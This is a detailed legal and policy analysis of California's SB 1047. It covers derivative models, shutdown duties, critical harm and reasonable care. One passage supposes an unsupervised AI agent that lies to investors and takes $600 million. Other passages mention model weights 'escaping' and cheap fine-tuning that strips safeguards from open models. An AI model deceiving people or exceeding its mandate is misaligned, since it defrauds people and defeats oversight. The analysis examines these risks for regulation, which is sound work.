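| Fine-tune | New covered model? | Derivative under the fine-tuning clause? | Responsible, on supporters' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^21 FLOP, $10,000 | No | No, it costs too little | Original developer |
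| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $28 million | No | Yes | Original developer |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $56 million | Yes | No | Fine-tuner |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $8 million | No, it costs too little | No, it costs too little and uses too much computing | Original developer |

The last row applies only if computing becomes seven times cheaper, which is more likely than it may seem. In August 2024, Mowshowitz presumed that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by January 2027.

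Under the literal reading, the original developer would perversely be responsible for a $28 million fine-tune, which it could hardly have tested in advance, but not for a $10,000 one, which would not count as a derivative. This reading would also have reopened the loophole that the committee had closed in June. A developer could have spent $10,000 fine-tuning its own model, released only the fine-tuned version, and argued that it was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Since companies fine-tune nearly every chatbot before release, the bill would have applied to almost nothing.

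Supporters read the clause differently. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, with no minimum cost. Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million "are the responsibility of the original developer". Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, also placed responsibility for them with the original model. Calvin explained only that the person doing a cheap fine-tune has no obligations, which is true on either reading.

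A court would have had several ways to reach the supporters' result. It could have read "the cost of which" as referring to the ceiling rather than to the computing actually used. A derivative would then be any copy whose fine-tuning stays below a combined limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million, so all the cheap fine-tunes would count as derivatives again. The fourth item on the list might also have led to that result, because almost everyone who runs a model combines it with other software. The bill also directed courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes.

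To include both the $10,000 fine-tune and the $8 million one, a court would have had to read the clause as covering every fine-tune that did not create a new covered model. Ignoring the cost condition would have made the $10,000 fine-tune a derivative, but the $8 million one would still have been excluded because it exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The gap would have mattered less than the table suggests, because the original developer also had duties for the original model. Its testing had to address "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards. A company that published a model knowing that $10,000 of fine-tuning would enable it to give competent help with weapons could also have violated the ban on releasing covered models that posed an unreasonable risk, however the bill classified the fine-tuned copy.

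Lawyers summarizing the bill for clients seem to have missed the problem:

- Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated the clause with the words "exceeds $10 million" intact.
- Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reversed the computing limit, so that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is the test for a new covered model.
- Pillsbury (2024) left out both numbers and described any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative.
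- JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024) left fine-tuned copies out of its definition of a derivative altogether.

None of the four mentions the gap when defining the term. The legislators did not fix it either. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the same wording in the August 22 text and the enrolled bill. The most likely explanation is that a drafter copied the cost phrase from the definition of a new covered model, where "exceeds" was right, into the definition of a derivative, where it was wrong.

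### Fine-tuning in stages

Open-weight models often pass through several hands. Suppose three unrelated companies fine-tune the same model in turn, each using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 6 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Calvin explained that the August amendments dealt with this case because a company that downloads an open model may not know how much it has already been fine-tuned. A company would have become a developer only if it did the full amount of fine-tuning itself, so none of the three would have had duties. On the supporters' account, the original developer would have answered for the result, even though the later companies had added more than half as much training as the model started with.

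Companies might also have deliberately split a large fine-tune among themselves. Calvin relied on the common law to stop them, and Mowshowitz expected a court to ask "who are you kidding". The enrolled text gave the state a firmer legal basis. It defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so three firms that divided the work by agreement could have counted as one developer.

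Even a single very large fine-tune would not have released the original developer completely. The fine-tuner would have become the developer of the new model and would have had to write its own protocol before starting work. But the original developer's testing procedure would also have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way. Mowshowitz described the new model as the fine-tuner's responsibility "rather than yours", which is right about the finished model but leaves out the original developer's duty to plan ahead.

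### Shutting down copies that other people hold

Many open-weight developers objected most to the shutdown requirement. It seemed to make publishing weights impossible, because a company would have to be able to switch off a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models.

Before June 18, SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on computers within the custody, control or possession of the original developer or of "a person that operates a computing cluster". This already left out a copy on a stranger's laptop, but it seemed to cover a stranger's copy on a large commercial cluster, even though the original developer had no power over it. The drafters had tried to fix this with an exception for models obtained under licenses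 that the licensor granted without discretion or separate negotiation, which is roughly how open-weight licenses work. The Chamber, with some justification, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

The June rewrite replaced all this with a short list: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee's staff explained that a developer could now put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the words about control applied only to derivatives, and a full shutdown meant stopping "any" of the items on the list, so a developer that could halt only its training run might have claimed to comply. The enrolled text required stopping "all" of the items and limited both models and derivatives to those the developer controlled.

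SB 1047 did not define control. If a cloud company hosts a model under a license that the developer can revoke, the developer arguably controls that copy, but the text does not settle the question. The bill separately required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The cluster operator, rather than the developer, could therefore have stopped a third party's copy running at that scale.

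The bill did not require anyone to be able to shut down copies running anywhere else. Mowshowitz pointed out that this in effect exempted open-weight models from a safety requirement that closed models had to meet, and he worried about what would happen if the world ever needed to shut one down. The shutdown rule in the final bill did not ban open models, despite the claim that it did.

### The rest of the open-weight objection

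Narrowing the shutdown duty did not resolve a more serious complaint, that the original developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives it could not control. The Chamber thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Jess Miers, a visiting law professor at the University of Akron, argued in *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* (2024) that companies responsible for other people's modifications would stop allowing them, and that the startups depending on those modifications would disappear.

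Miers wrongly describes BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, as a covered model. Miers also objects that people who fine-tune models would have to carry out a safety assessment at every update, but those below the threshold would have had no duties. Miers was right, however, that the bill made original developers answer for derivatives, and the burden would have been uneven. A company that only sells access to its model can inspect the fine-tuning data its customers upload and refuse some jobs, while a company that has published the weights can do neither. The second company also could not have used its license to shift liability for a violation to users, because the enrolled text voided any contract that did so in exchange for access.

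In its letter, Anthropic gave a reason for holding the original developer responsible anyway. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to avoid destructive behavior, and that they therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic downstream uses. It wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe if defects in their safety plans had contributed, even if a downstream actor had partly caused it. The argument is more convincing for closed models than for open ones. If cheap fine-tuning can remove an open model's refusals, its developer is in a position closer to the laptop manufacturer's, though it can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what a fine-tuned version can do, and decide not to publish the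 weights.

The bill's defenders were content with that. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign for the bill answered that a developer could open-source a covered model after testing its safety and reaching a reasonable conclusion about the results. Mowshowitz argued more bluntly that if Meta could not release a model without negligently enabling a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, it should not release the model, and that the problem was its business model.

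SB 1047 did not ban open-weight models, but it could have stopped the release of a particular one. How often it would have done so depended on the next generation of models, which neither side could predict in 2024. If safeguards come off easily and those models give real help to a weapons builder, perhaps no frontier model could have been published responsibly, and Miers's fear about the startups would have been justified. If frontier models add little to what people can find elsewhere, the duty would have meant some testing and paperwork for open-weight developers. The bill's causation rules, which changed in August, excluded harms that the developer's release had not materially enabled.

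### The European rule for modifiers

The European Union had to answer the same question under its AI Act, which places duties on the "providers" of general-purpose AI models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission proposed an indicative test under which someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The test has no cost condition.

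For an original trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, the European line is about 3.3 × 10^25, very close to SB 1047's. The $10,000 fine-tune and the 2 × 10^25 one would not make anyone a provider. Both of the 4 × 10^25 fine-tunes would, even though one cost $56 million and the other $8 million, because the European line does not depend on cost. If the original had instead taken 10^27 FLOP, the $56 million fine-tune would still have created a new covered model in California, but it would be far below the European line, at only 4 percent of the original training compute.

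Like the 25 percent rule that California's drafters dropped, the European test uses a fraction of the computing that the original model took, a figure the modifier may not have. The Commission provided a fallback for modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate that figure. For the most capable models, they compare their own computing with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (10^25). A company that fine-tunes with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore not a provider if it knows that the original took 10^26, but it becomes one if the original developer has kept the figure secret and the company cannot estimate it.

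## Critical harm: which disasters counted and who caused them

A developer had to guard against only one class of outcomes, which SB 1047 called "critical harm". A covered model that libeled a politician or rejected job applicants because of their race might have broken other laws, but not this one. The text that the California Legislature passed listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
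- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's own conduct, if it acted with limited human oversight and a human doing the same would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
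- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A harm also counted only if a covered model or derivative had "caused or materially enabled" it. Three exclusions ruled out cases where the link to the model or its developer was too weak.

### Casualties, dollars and places

SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties" and did not specify whether injuries counted. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. It would easily qualify if injuries counted, but if only deaths did, a court would have had to decide whether a dozen or so were enough. SB 53 later set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The ambiguity in SB 1047 would have mattered more in a lawsuit than in safety testing, since no test can distinguish a model that might help kill 40 people from one that might help kill 60.

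The dollar figure was precise, but developers would have struggled to apply it in advance. In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, called $500 million "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. If a model broke into a simulated water utility in three of ten attempts, the developer could turn that result into dollars only by guessing who might attack, how many real utilities shared the weakness and how fast they could recover. The institute wanted to remove the threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but then a model that could help with a minor break-in would also have qualified, and the bill would no longer have been limited to catastrophes.

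The institute also pointed out that the weapons clause did not cover property damage. A radioactive device that made a city center uninhabitable, at a cost of billions, would not have met it if nobody was hurt. In the April draft, the other two specific clauses covered only monetary damage. The June 18 rewrite added mass casualties to those two but left the weapons clause unchanged, so the radioactive device could have qualified only under "other grave harms".

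The cyberattack clause covered only attacks on "critical" infrastructure, meaning infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California. A cyberattack that blacked out Chicago would not have qualified unless losing Chicago's grid would have had that effect in California. The weapons and autonomous-conduct clauses had no such geographic limit.

### From hazardous capability to critical harm

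Until June, the main concept was "hazardous capability". In its April 8 text, the California Legislature defined it as a covered model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms. "Critical harm" meant a harm on that list.

The likelihood that a model will cause harm depends not only on its capabilities but also on who can use it and what prevents them from misusing it. Suppose a model can design a dangerous virus, but its developer offers it only to forty vetted laboratories and checks every query. The model has a hazardous capability despite these restrictions, but the developer may have a good argument that the risk of an attack is small.

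In the April text, a developer's exemption from most duties depended on hazardous capability, while the ban on releasing a model depended on the risk of critical harm. Once the June rewrite abolished the exemption, a separate concept of capability was largely unnecessary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a more modest reason for removing it, saying that the bill alternated between the two terms although it defined critical harm only by reference to the definition of hazardous capability.

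The enrolled text still required developers to assess capabilities before release, but a developer that found a dangerous capability could rely on safeguards to reduce the risk. The standard of reasonable care determined how much it had to do. Being able to rely on safeguards was more useful to companies that kept their weights private, since banning an account doesn't stop someone from running a downloaded copy of the model.

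The drafters changed other parts of the definition as well:

| Version in 2024 | Required link between model and harm | Conduct by the model itself | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | Any violation of the Penal Code | "Other threats" |
| June 5 | Same test, but compared with having no covered model that lacked an exemption | A violation that injured someone, or stole or damaged property | "Other grave threats" |
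| June 18 | Caused or enabled, except through publicly accessible information | A serious or violent felony | "Other grave harms" |
| Enrolled | Caused or materially enabled, with three exclusions | A crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | "Other grave harms" |

The June 5 test was circular because a capability was hazardous if the harm would be much harder to cause without a non-exempt model, and a model could be exempt only if it had no hazardous capability. The drafters presumably wanted to compare a new model with what people could already do using models judged safe. That was a sensible aim, but few readers could have followed the wording.

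### The robot with a knife

The Assembly committee objected that the "significantly more difficult" test might exclude some harms. For example, the bill might not apply if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

The objection to the test is a good one, although a single robot with a knife is a strange example of a catastrophe. The attack would not have come near $500 million in damage, and the clause on autonomous conduct did not yet count casualties. When a terrorist asks for a weapons recipe, it makes sense to compare what the terrorist could do with and without the model. That comparison fails for a machine that acts on its own, because its maker never intended an attack. Any adult could have carried out the same attack, but without the robot there would not have been one. People already commit most of the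 crimes that an unsupervised AI agent might commit, such as emptying bank accounts, so the test could have excluded much of what the autonomous-conduct clause was meant to cover.

Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore dropped the difficulty test and excluded harms resulting from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

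### How much help was "material"?

The June rewrite covered harms that a model "caused or enabled". The August amendments changed this to "caused or materially enabled", without defining "materially".

*my takes on sb 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers one interpretation, which its author checked with a law professor recommended by one of the bill's sponsors. On this view, a model materially enables a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If a terrorist gets the same advice from a model as from Google, the model has not materially enabled the attack. If the model halves the cost of a bioweapon, it probably still hasn't, since a determined terrorist would pay double. If it makes the weapon a hundred times cheaper, it probably has. It probably also has if it gives advice that every human expert would refuse to give on moral grounds.

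But the ratio alone does not determine whether a group needed the model. Suppose a weapon would cost $10 million without the model and $5 million with it. A group with $20 million could have built it anyway, but a group with $6 million could afford it only with the model. A developer cannot know before release which kind of group will try to use the model.

Calvin, writing for one of the sponsors, gave an easier case, in which a malicious actor modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. Calvin argued that if access to the safe model "didn't help", its developer has not materially enabled the harm. The LessWrong interpretation also excludes models that helped but were not decisive, and the bill did not specify which interpretation was correct. California courts ordinarily ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in a harm, meaning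 more than a remote or trivial one, and would probably have started with that test.

### Published papers and assembled plans

By August the public-information exclusion was longer and applied if the information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives.

If a covered model repeats the main steps of a paper on making a nerve agent that anyone can read online, the exclusion applies and any resulting attack is not a critical harm. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the paper is too technical for a layperson to use and the model explains it in plain English.

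Commenters on *my takes on sb 1047* disagreed about this case. One thought the "ordinary person" of negligence law knows little more than that ice makes roads slippery, so developers could be liable for explaining things that any programmer or biologist considers basic. Another answered that an ordinary person only had to be able to access the information, not know it already. Ordinary people can already ask smaller AI models, which the bill didn't cover, to explain technical language.

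The second commenter has the better reading of the text. Oddly, that reading would have made developers of covered models responsible for less as models below the $100 million floor improved, because those models would have made more information accessible from a source that was not a covered model. A company could have trained a $90 million model with no safety duties under the bill, and any dangerous information the public got from it could have excused the developers of $200 million models that provided the same information.

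The first commenter also compared a model to a brilliant biology teacher on YouTube. Nobody would hold the teacher liable if a viewer used the videos to build a weapon, the commenter argued, so a developer whose model gives equally good explanations shouldn't be punished either. The reply was that a model is more like a private tutor. If a tutor's student built a bioweapon, investigators would want to know whether the tutor was knowingly involved. The exclusion also addresses part of the complaint, because a model that only repeated the videos' content would be repeating public information.

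Now suppose no single source contains a usable plan. The model collects a few facts from each of fifty papers, corrects two errors and puts the steps in order. A developer could argue that every fact was public. The state could answer that the relevant information was the plan, which nobody could have found anywhere. Calvin sided with the state, writing that the "expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make and release a bioweapon would be a critical harm. I expect most courts would agree, since the exclusion referred to the information a model outputs, which here is the plan.

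The bill did not mention combinations of public facts, however, and a court need not adopt a sponsor's explanation.

When the Assembly committee proposed the exclusion in June, it called it "imperfect" for two reasons. First, a federal law, Section 230, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, and the committee thought advanced AI would in effect inherit some of that protection by repeating what was online. Second, the exclusion did not account for the possibility that information online had come from another advanced AI. The August wording only partly solved the second problem. If a covered model writes a plan and a user posts it on a website, a later developer could argue that the website is now a separate source.

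### Combined software and the developer's own part

Another exclusion applied when someone combined a covered model with other software and the model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to do harm. Suppose a criminal group's hacking tool shuts down hospitals across California and uses a covered model only to translate the ransom notes. The exclusion would apply because the tool would have broken in just as well without the model. The exclusion would not apply if the model had found the security flaws that the tool exploits.

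Ball raised a case between these two in an email about an early draft, published by Marginal Revolution as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. He thought someone who used GPT-4 to write a phishing email to a wastewater plant had "quite possibly" "used" a hazardous capability. But that draft required the harm to be much more difficult to cause without the model, and people often write phishing emails without help. The enrolled text excluded this case more clearly, because it required the model to conduct the cyberattack or give precise instructions for it. An agent that wrote and sent 50,000 personalized emails might well have met that condition.

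The remaining exclusion covered harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had neither caused nor materially enabled. Because the list included "storage", a harm could still count if thieves stole an unreleased model's weights from the developer's servers and used them in an attack.

### An agent that steals $600 million

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to sell investments and leaves it unsupervised. The agent finds that lying works and takes $3,000 from each of 200,000 people, or $600 million.

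The fraud would probably have counted as a critical harm. The agent had limited oversight and caused property loss, as the autonomous-conduct clause required, and a human who knowingly told the same lies for money would be guilty of theft. Theft requires intent, however, and the company's lawyers might argue that nobody can prove what an AI intends. The June text had avoided this problem by referring to a hypothetical human "with the requisite mental state", but the enrolled text omitted those words. The lawyers might also argue that the victims suffered a "loss" rather than the $500 million of "damage" that the clause required, but this argument is weak because the clause expressly included conduct that results in property loss.

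Ordinary fraud would probably not have counted under the June 18 wording, which required a serious or violent felony. California's lists of those felonies include robbery but not ordinary fraud.

If human criminals had stolen the same $600 million with the help of a voice-cloning model, the autonomous-conduct clause would not have applied, because people were directing the fraud. The state would have had to rely on the catch-all. This distinction has some logic, because prosecutors can charge human fraudsters but not an agent. CalChamber (2024) preferred to hold liable the user who intended the harm, but that rule has a weakness when an agent steals the money, because there may be no such user.

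### Military use

Anthropic asked the Legislature to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives. It did not want a company to be liable for the government's authorized use of force, and thought debate about military AI belonged at the federal level. The enrolled definition did not include this exclusion.

Many military uses would have fallen outside it anyway. An American cyberattack on a foreign power grid would rarely disable anything California depends on. A lawful strike with conventional weapons is not a crime when a soldier carries it out, so it would not have met the autonomous-conduct clause either. The government also could not be a "developer", because the bill applied only to nongovernmental persons and organizations.

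The bill gave companies that supplied the government less protection than Anthropic wanted. It lifted the main safety duties only where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a company's federal contract. If the contract did not mention testing, there was no conflict and the duties still applied. They also applied to any other use of the same model. The main uncertainty was whether a lawful but very destructive military operation could count as an "other grave harm" under the catch-all.

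### "Other grave harms"

Anthropic also wanted to delete the catch-all, which it called vague. The Legislature kept it.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm included a catch-all clause because nobody in 2024 could list every disaster that a future model might cause. The specific clauses also had gaps, such as a radioactive device that contaminates a city without hurting anyone. Critics worried that officials would stretch the catch-all to cover political misinformation. That seems unlikely, because the harm had to be comparable in severity to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and courts usually limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things like those on the list. However, the bill also directed courts to interpret it liberally.

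The catch-all caused more trouble where a harm narrowly missed a specific clause. Suppose a cyberattack does $700 million of damage to a chain of clothing stores. Stores are not critical infrastructure, so the cyberattack clause does not apply. If the catch-all covers the attack anyway, the word "critical" in the cyberattack clause has almost no effect. If the catch-all excludes such near misses, it covers only kinds of disaster that the drafters had not thought of, and a developer has no obvious way to test for those before release.

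### "Science fiction, codified in law"

In the email that Marginal Revolution published, Ball argued more broadly that the bill wrote science fiction into law. Ball pointed to models that commit crimes autonomously, causing "tens of millions in damage", and to model weights that "escape" from data centers. The damage figure was wrong, since the bill required $500 million. The bill did use the word "escape", which stayed in the enrolled text's list of safety incidents.

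The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, similarly objected that the bill would force developers to write "speculative fiction" about threats with "no basis in reality". Staff at the Senate Judiciary Committee replied that industry leaders had said the opposite. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who supported the bill, called the risks "very real".

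The reply shows that people who knew the technology well took the threat seriously, though their signatures are not evidence that a model could do $500 million of damage. Anthropic was more specific in July 2024, writing that existing systems were mostly not yet capable of such harm, but that the trend suggested a strong likelihood that they soon would be. If so, Ball was right to call the models hypothetical, but that was a poor reason not to prepare for them.

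The drafters also replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which sounds less like science fiction and could describe a company that leaves a software agent running over a weekend. In June 2025 the same Senate committee considered AB 316, a bill on liability for harm caused by AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the bill would stop defendants from arguing in court that the AI had caused the harm autonomously.

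## Reasonable care: how safe a developer had to be

Nobody could have shown that a covered model carried no risk of critical harm, so SB 1047 needed a standard for how much risk was acceptable, or how hard a developer had to work to reduce it. The drafters changed that standard three times between March and August 2024, making the wording less strict each time.

| Version in 2024 | What the developer had to show | How it vouched for this |
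|---|---|---|
| March 20 | For an exemption, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Certificate under penalty of perjury |
| June 5 | For an exemption, "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability | Certificate under penalty of perjury |
| June 18 | "Reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury |
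| August (enrolled) | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model | Signed statement, with no perjury clause |

### A high bar for the exemption

The early drafts used their strictest safety standard only to decide whether a developer qualified for an exemption. As the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described the March text, a developer making a "positive safety determination" had to rule out a hazardous capability and also anything close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications. A model that could guide a novice through eight of the ten steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen would presumably have failed, but its developer would have lost only the exemption.

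This bar was the test for the exemption, but opponents often described it as a requirement for every developer. Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said that anyone developing a covered model must affirm that it had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one.

In the June 5 text, developers needed "reasonable assurance" to claim the exemption, and the same standard governed the safety protocols of those who did not claim it. The drafters added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), opponents nevertheless kept saying that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could end in catastrophe, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". The commentary suggests that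 this misreading helped get the phrase removed from the bill.

A developer could also take a shortcut to the exemption if the new model would be no more capable than one that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that was already exempt. The shortcut relied on the benchmarks in the definition of a covered model, but the drafters had just deleted those benchmarks.

### The catch-22

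The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the exemption also created a catch-22, because a developer could not judge a model without training it and could not train it without judging it first.

The second half of the Chamber's argument was wrong. The March text required a developer only to determine "whether" it could make a positive safety determination, and the Senate committee's staff expected most developers to conclude that they could not. By June the text said only that a developer "may" make the determination, but the Chamber repeated its argument almost word for word.

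The Chamber was right, though, that the exemption required a prediction few developers could make, and attached a criminal penalty to the certificate. The June 18 rewrite by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) abolished the exemption and required developers to write a safety plan before training and assess the model afterwards. This order makes more sense, because a developer can plan a model's tests before training it but can't yet know the results.

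The change added requirements for large models that were plainly harmless. In CalMatters' transcript of the June 18 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a scientist from a San Diego weather-forecasting company said the company might one day spend $100 million on training. If its model also passed 10^26 FLOP, the company could probably have certified under the old text that a weather model could not design a virus. Under the new text, it would have needed a safety protocol and, eventually, annual audits.

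The rewrite left smaller versions of the same problem. The June 18 text still required developers to identify, before training, the specific tests that would provide reasonable assurance, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. In its July letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic objected that training can take months and that nobody can specify every test so far ahead. It also pointed out that the bill might prevent developers from giving a model to outside experts for testing until they had tested it themselves. The August amendments addressed both points by moving the detailed record of tests to the period before release and exempting "reasonable evaluation" from the duties that applied before use.

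### Perjury

The possibility of perjury charges alarmed critics of SB 1047. Chamber of Progress warned that a company that failed to imagine every bad use of its model could face a perjury charge, with up to four years in prison. Brookings reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted a similar claim. In a newspaper article that Chamber of Progress quoted, Ball compared investigating a developer for perjury after a cyberattack to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

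Contrary to these warnings, an honest mistake would not have been perjury. Perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing that it is false, and Wiener wrote to Y Combinator that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions would not qualify. The early drafts also protected a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith. It remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

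Executives still had some reason to worry. California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true the same as one the speaker knows to be false. An honest belief is a defense, but an executive who signed an unqualified assurance of safety without a real basis for it would have taken a risk. A careful lawyer would have advised stating the uncertainty in the certificate, and the state probably should have wanted it stated.

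The August amendments replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance". Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies would apply to these statements. Brookings doubted that the change mattered much, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convictions are rarer still. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought removing the perjury penalty and changing the legal standard improved the bill's chances in the Assembly.

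### What negligence law already required

"Reasonable care" has a long history outside AI. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a "want of ordinary care or skill". A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and that this caused an injury. A driver who carelessly looks at a phone for ten seconds but hits nobody can't be sued for negligence, because there was no injury.

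The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This is circular, but courts have made the idea more specific. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under this test, leaving out the precaution is negligent if the burden is smaller. California juries weigh similar considerations, though they do not have to calculate anything.

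The formula is easy to apply to AI testing until one needs the probability. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told the June hearing that such testing took a matter of weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. Suppose another round costs $5 million:

- For a $500 million cyberattack, the tests are worth their cost if they lower the chance of the attack by more than one percentage point.
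- For a pandemic that does $500 billion of damage, a reduction of one in 100,000 is enough.

An expert who thinks the tests would lower the chance of the pandemic by one in a thousand would value them at $500 million. Another who puts the reduction at one in ten million would value them at $50,000. Both can accept the same definition of reasonable care and still disagree about whether the developer should run the tests.

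When courts cannot measure a risk, they often look at what others in the trade do. That custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that they might have avoided with working radio receivers. Few tug companies supplied receivers at the time, but Hand's court held the owner liable because receivers were cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not have defended itself just by showing that its competitors also skipped an inexpensive test.

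### The four factors

The drafters did not leave "reasonable care" entirely to this older law. The text that the California Legislature passed listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
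- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Suppose a company adopts an excellent protocol, then skips the last week of biological testing to launch before a rival. The protocol compares well with those of other companies, but its quality probably wouldn't impress a court, because the company didn't follow it.

The case is harder when a company runs every test its competitors run and misses a capability that all of them would have missed. The comparison with other developers helps the company. The state would have to show, as in the tugboat case, that a better test was available at a tolerable cost.

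Comparing a developer's precautions with those of other companies works less well for the company furthest ahead, since it may have no competitor with a comparably powerful model. It also depends on knowing what other companies do. The bill's requirement to publish safety protocols would have helped, although companies could have redacted trade secrets and details whose publication would threaten public safety.

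For open-weight models, reasonable care could have been demanding. Brookings cited evidence that someone could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that knew this could hardly have relied mainly on the model's refusals. It would have needed another reason to think the release was safe, such as tests showing that the model gave little real help even without its safeguards.

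The factors applied to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but the ban on release applied "if there is an unreasonable risk" and did not mention care. The text could have been clearer about how to judge that risk. A developer might test thoroughly, find nothing and release a model that turns out to give novices a workable plan for a bioweapon. It would have obeyed the ban if a court judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known, but broken it if the court judged the risk by what the model could actually do. Wiener had told the June hearing that he rejected strict liability, under which a company is liable however carefully it acted, which supports the more lenient reading.

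### Was the standard too vague?

Chamber of Progress quoted the Foundation for American Innovation's complaint about a "chillingly vague enforcement regime". The argument is that AI safety has no settled practice, so nobody can say what a reasonable developer would do. Developers therefore cannot know whether they are complying, and they may face large penalties if they guess wrong.

Safety practice was not yet settled, and Anthropic had the most direct evidence of this. Its own safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old in July 2024 and the first of its kind in the industry. Senior leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, but the company still found many ambiguities when it applied the plan to a product launch. Painter also told the hearing that there were many different ways to run the tests and that methods were still emerging.

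Supporters of the bill replied that the companies were already doing the work. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic had by then applied its policy to two major launches and found the burden reasonable. The Seoul promises show that a developer with no plan would have been unreasonable, but they leave open which plans were good enough, because companies can all have plans without agreeing on what an adequate one contains.

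Courts can decide what care is reasonable even when an industry has no settled practice. They have long judged the makers and users of new machines, partly by how carefully they acted given the uncertainty. A court can therefore consider how well a company investigated an unfamiliar risk. SB 1047 also required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

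The critics are more convincing when they argue that jurors who know that 10,000 people died will find it hard to imagine that the disaster once looked unlikely. The bill also made one judgment depend on another, since a developer had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether a risk was unreasonable. The Senate committee's staff had warned in April that the use of "reasonable" in so many definitions and standards raised concerns about how to interpret the bill. They wanted "concrete benchmarks and standards" for both developers and prosecutors. The four factors helped, but the Legislature did not say how to weigh them or what a good protocol looked like.

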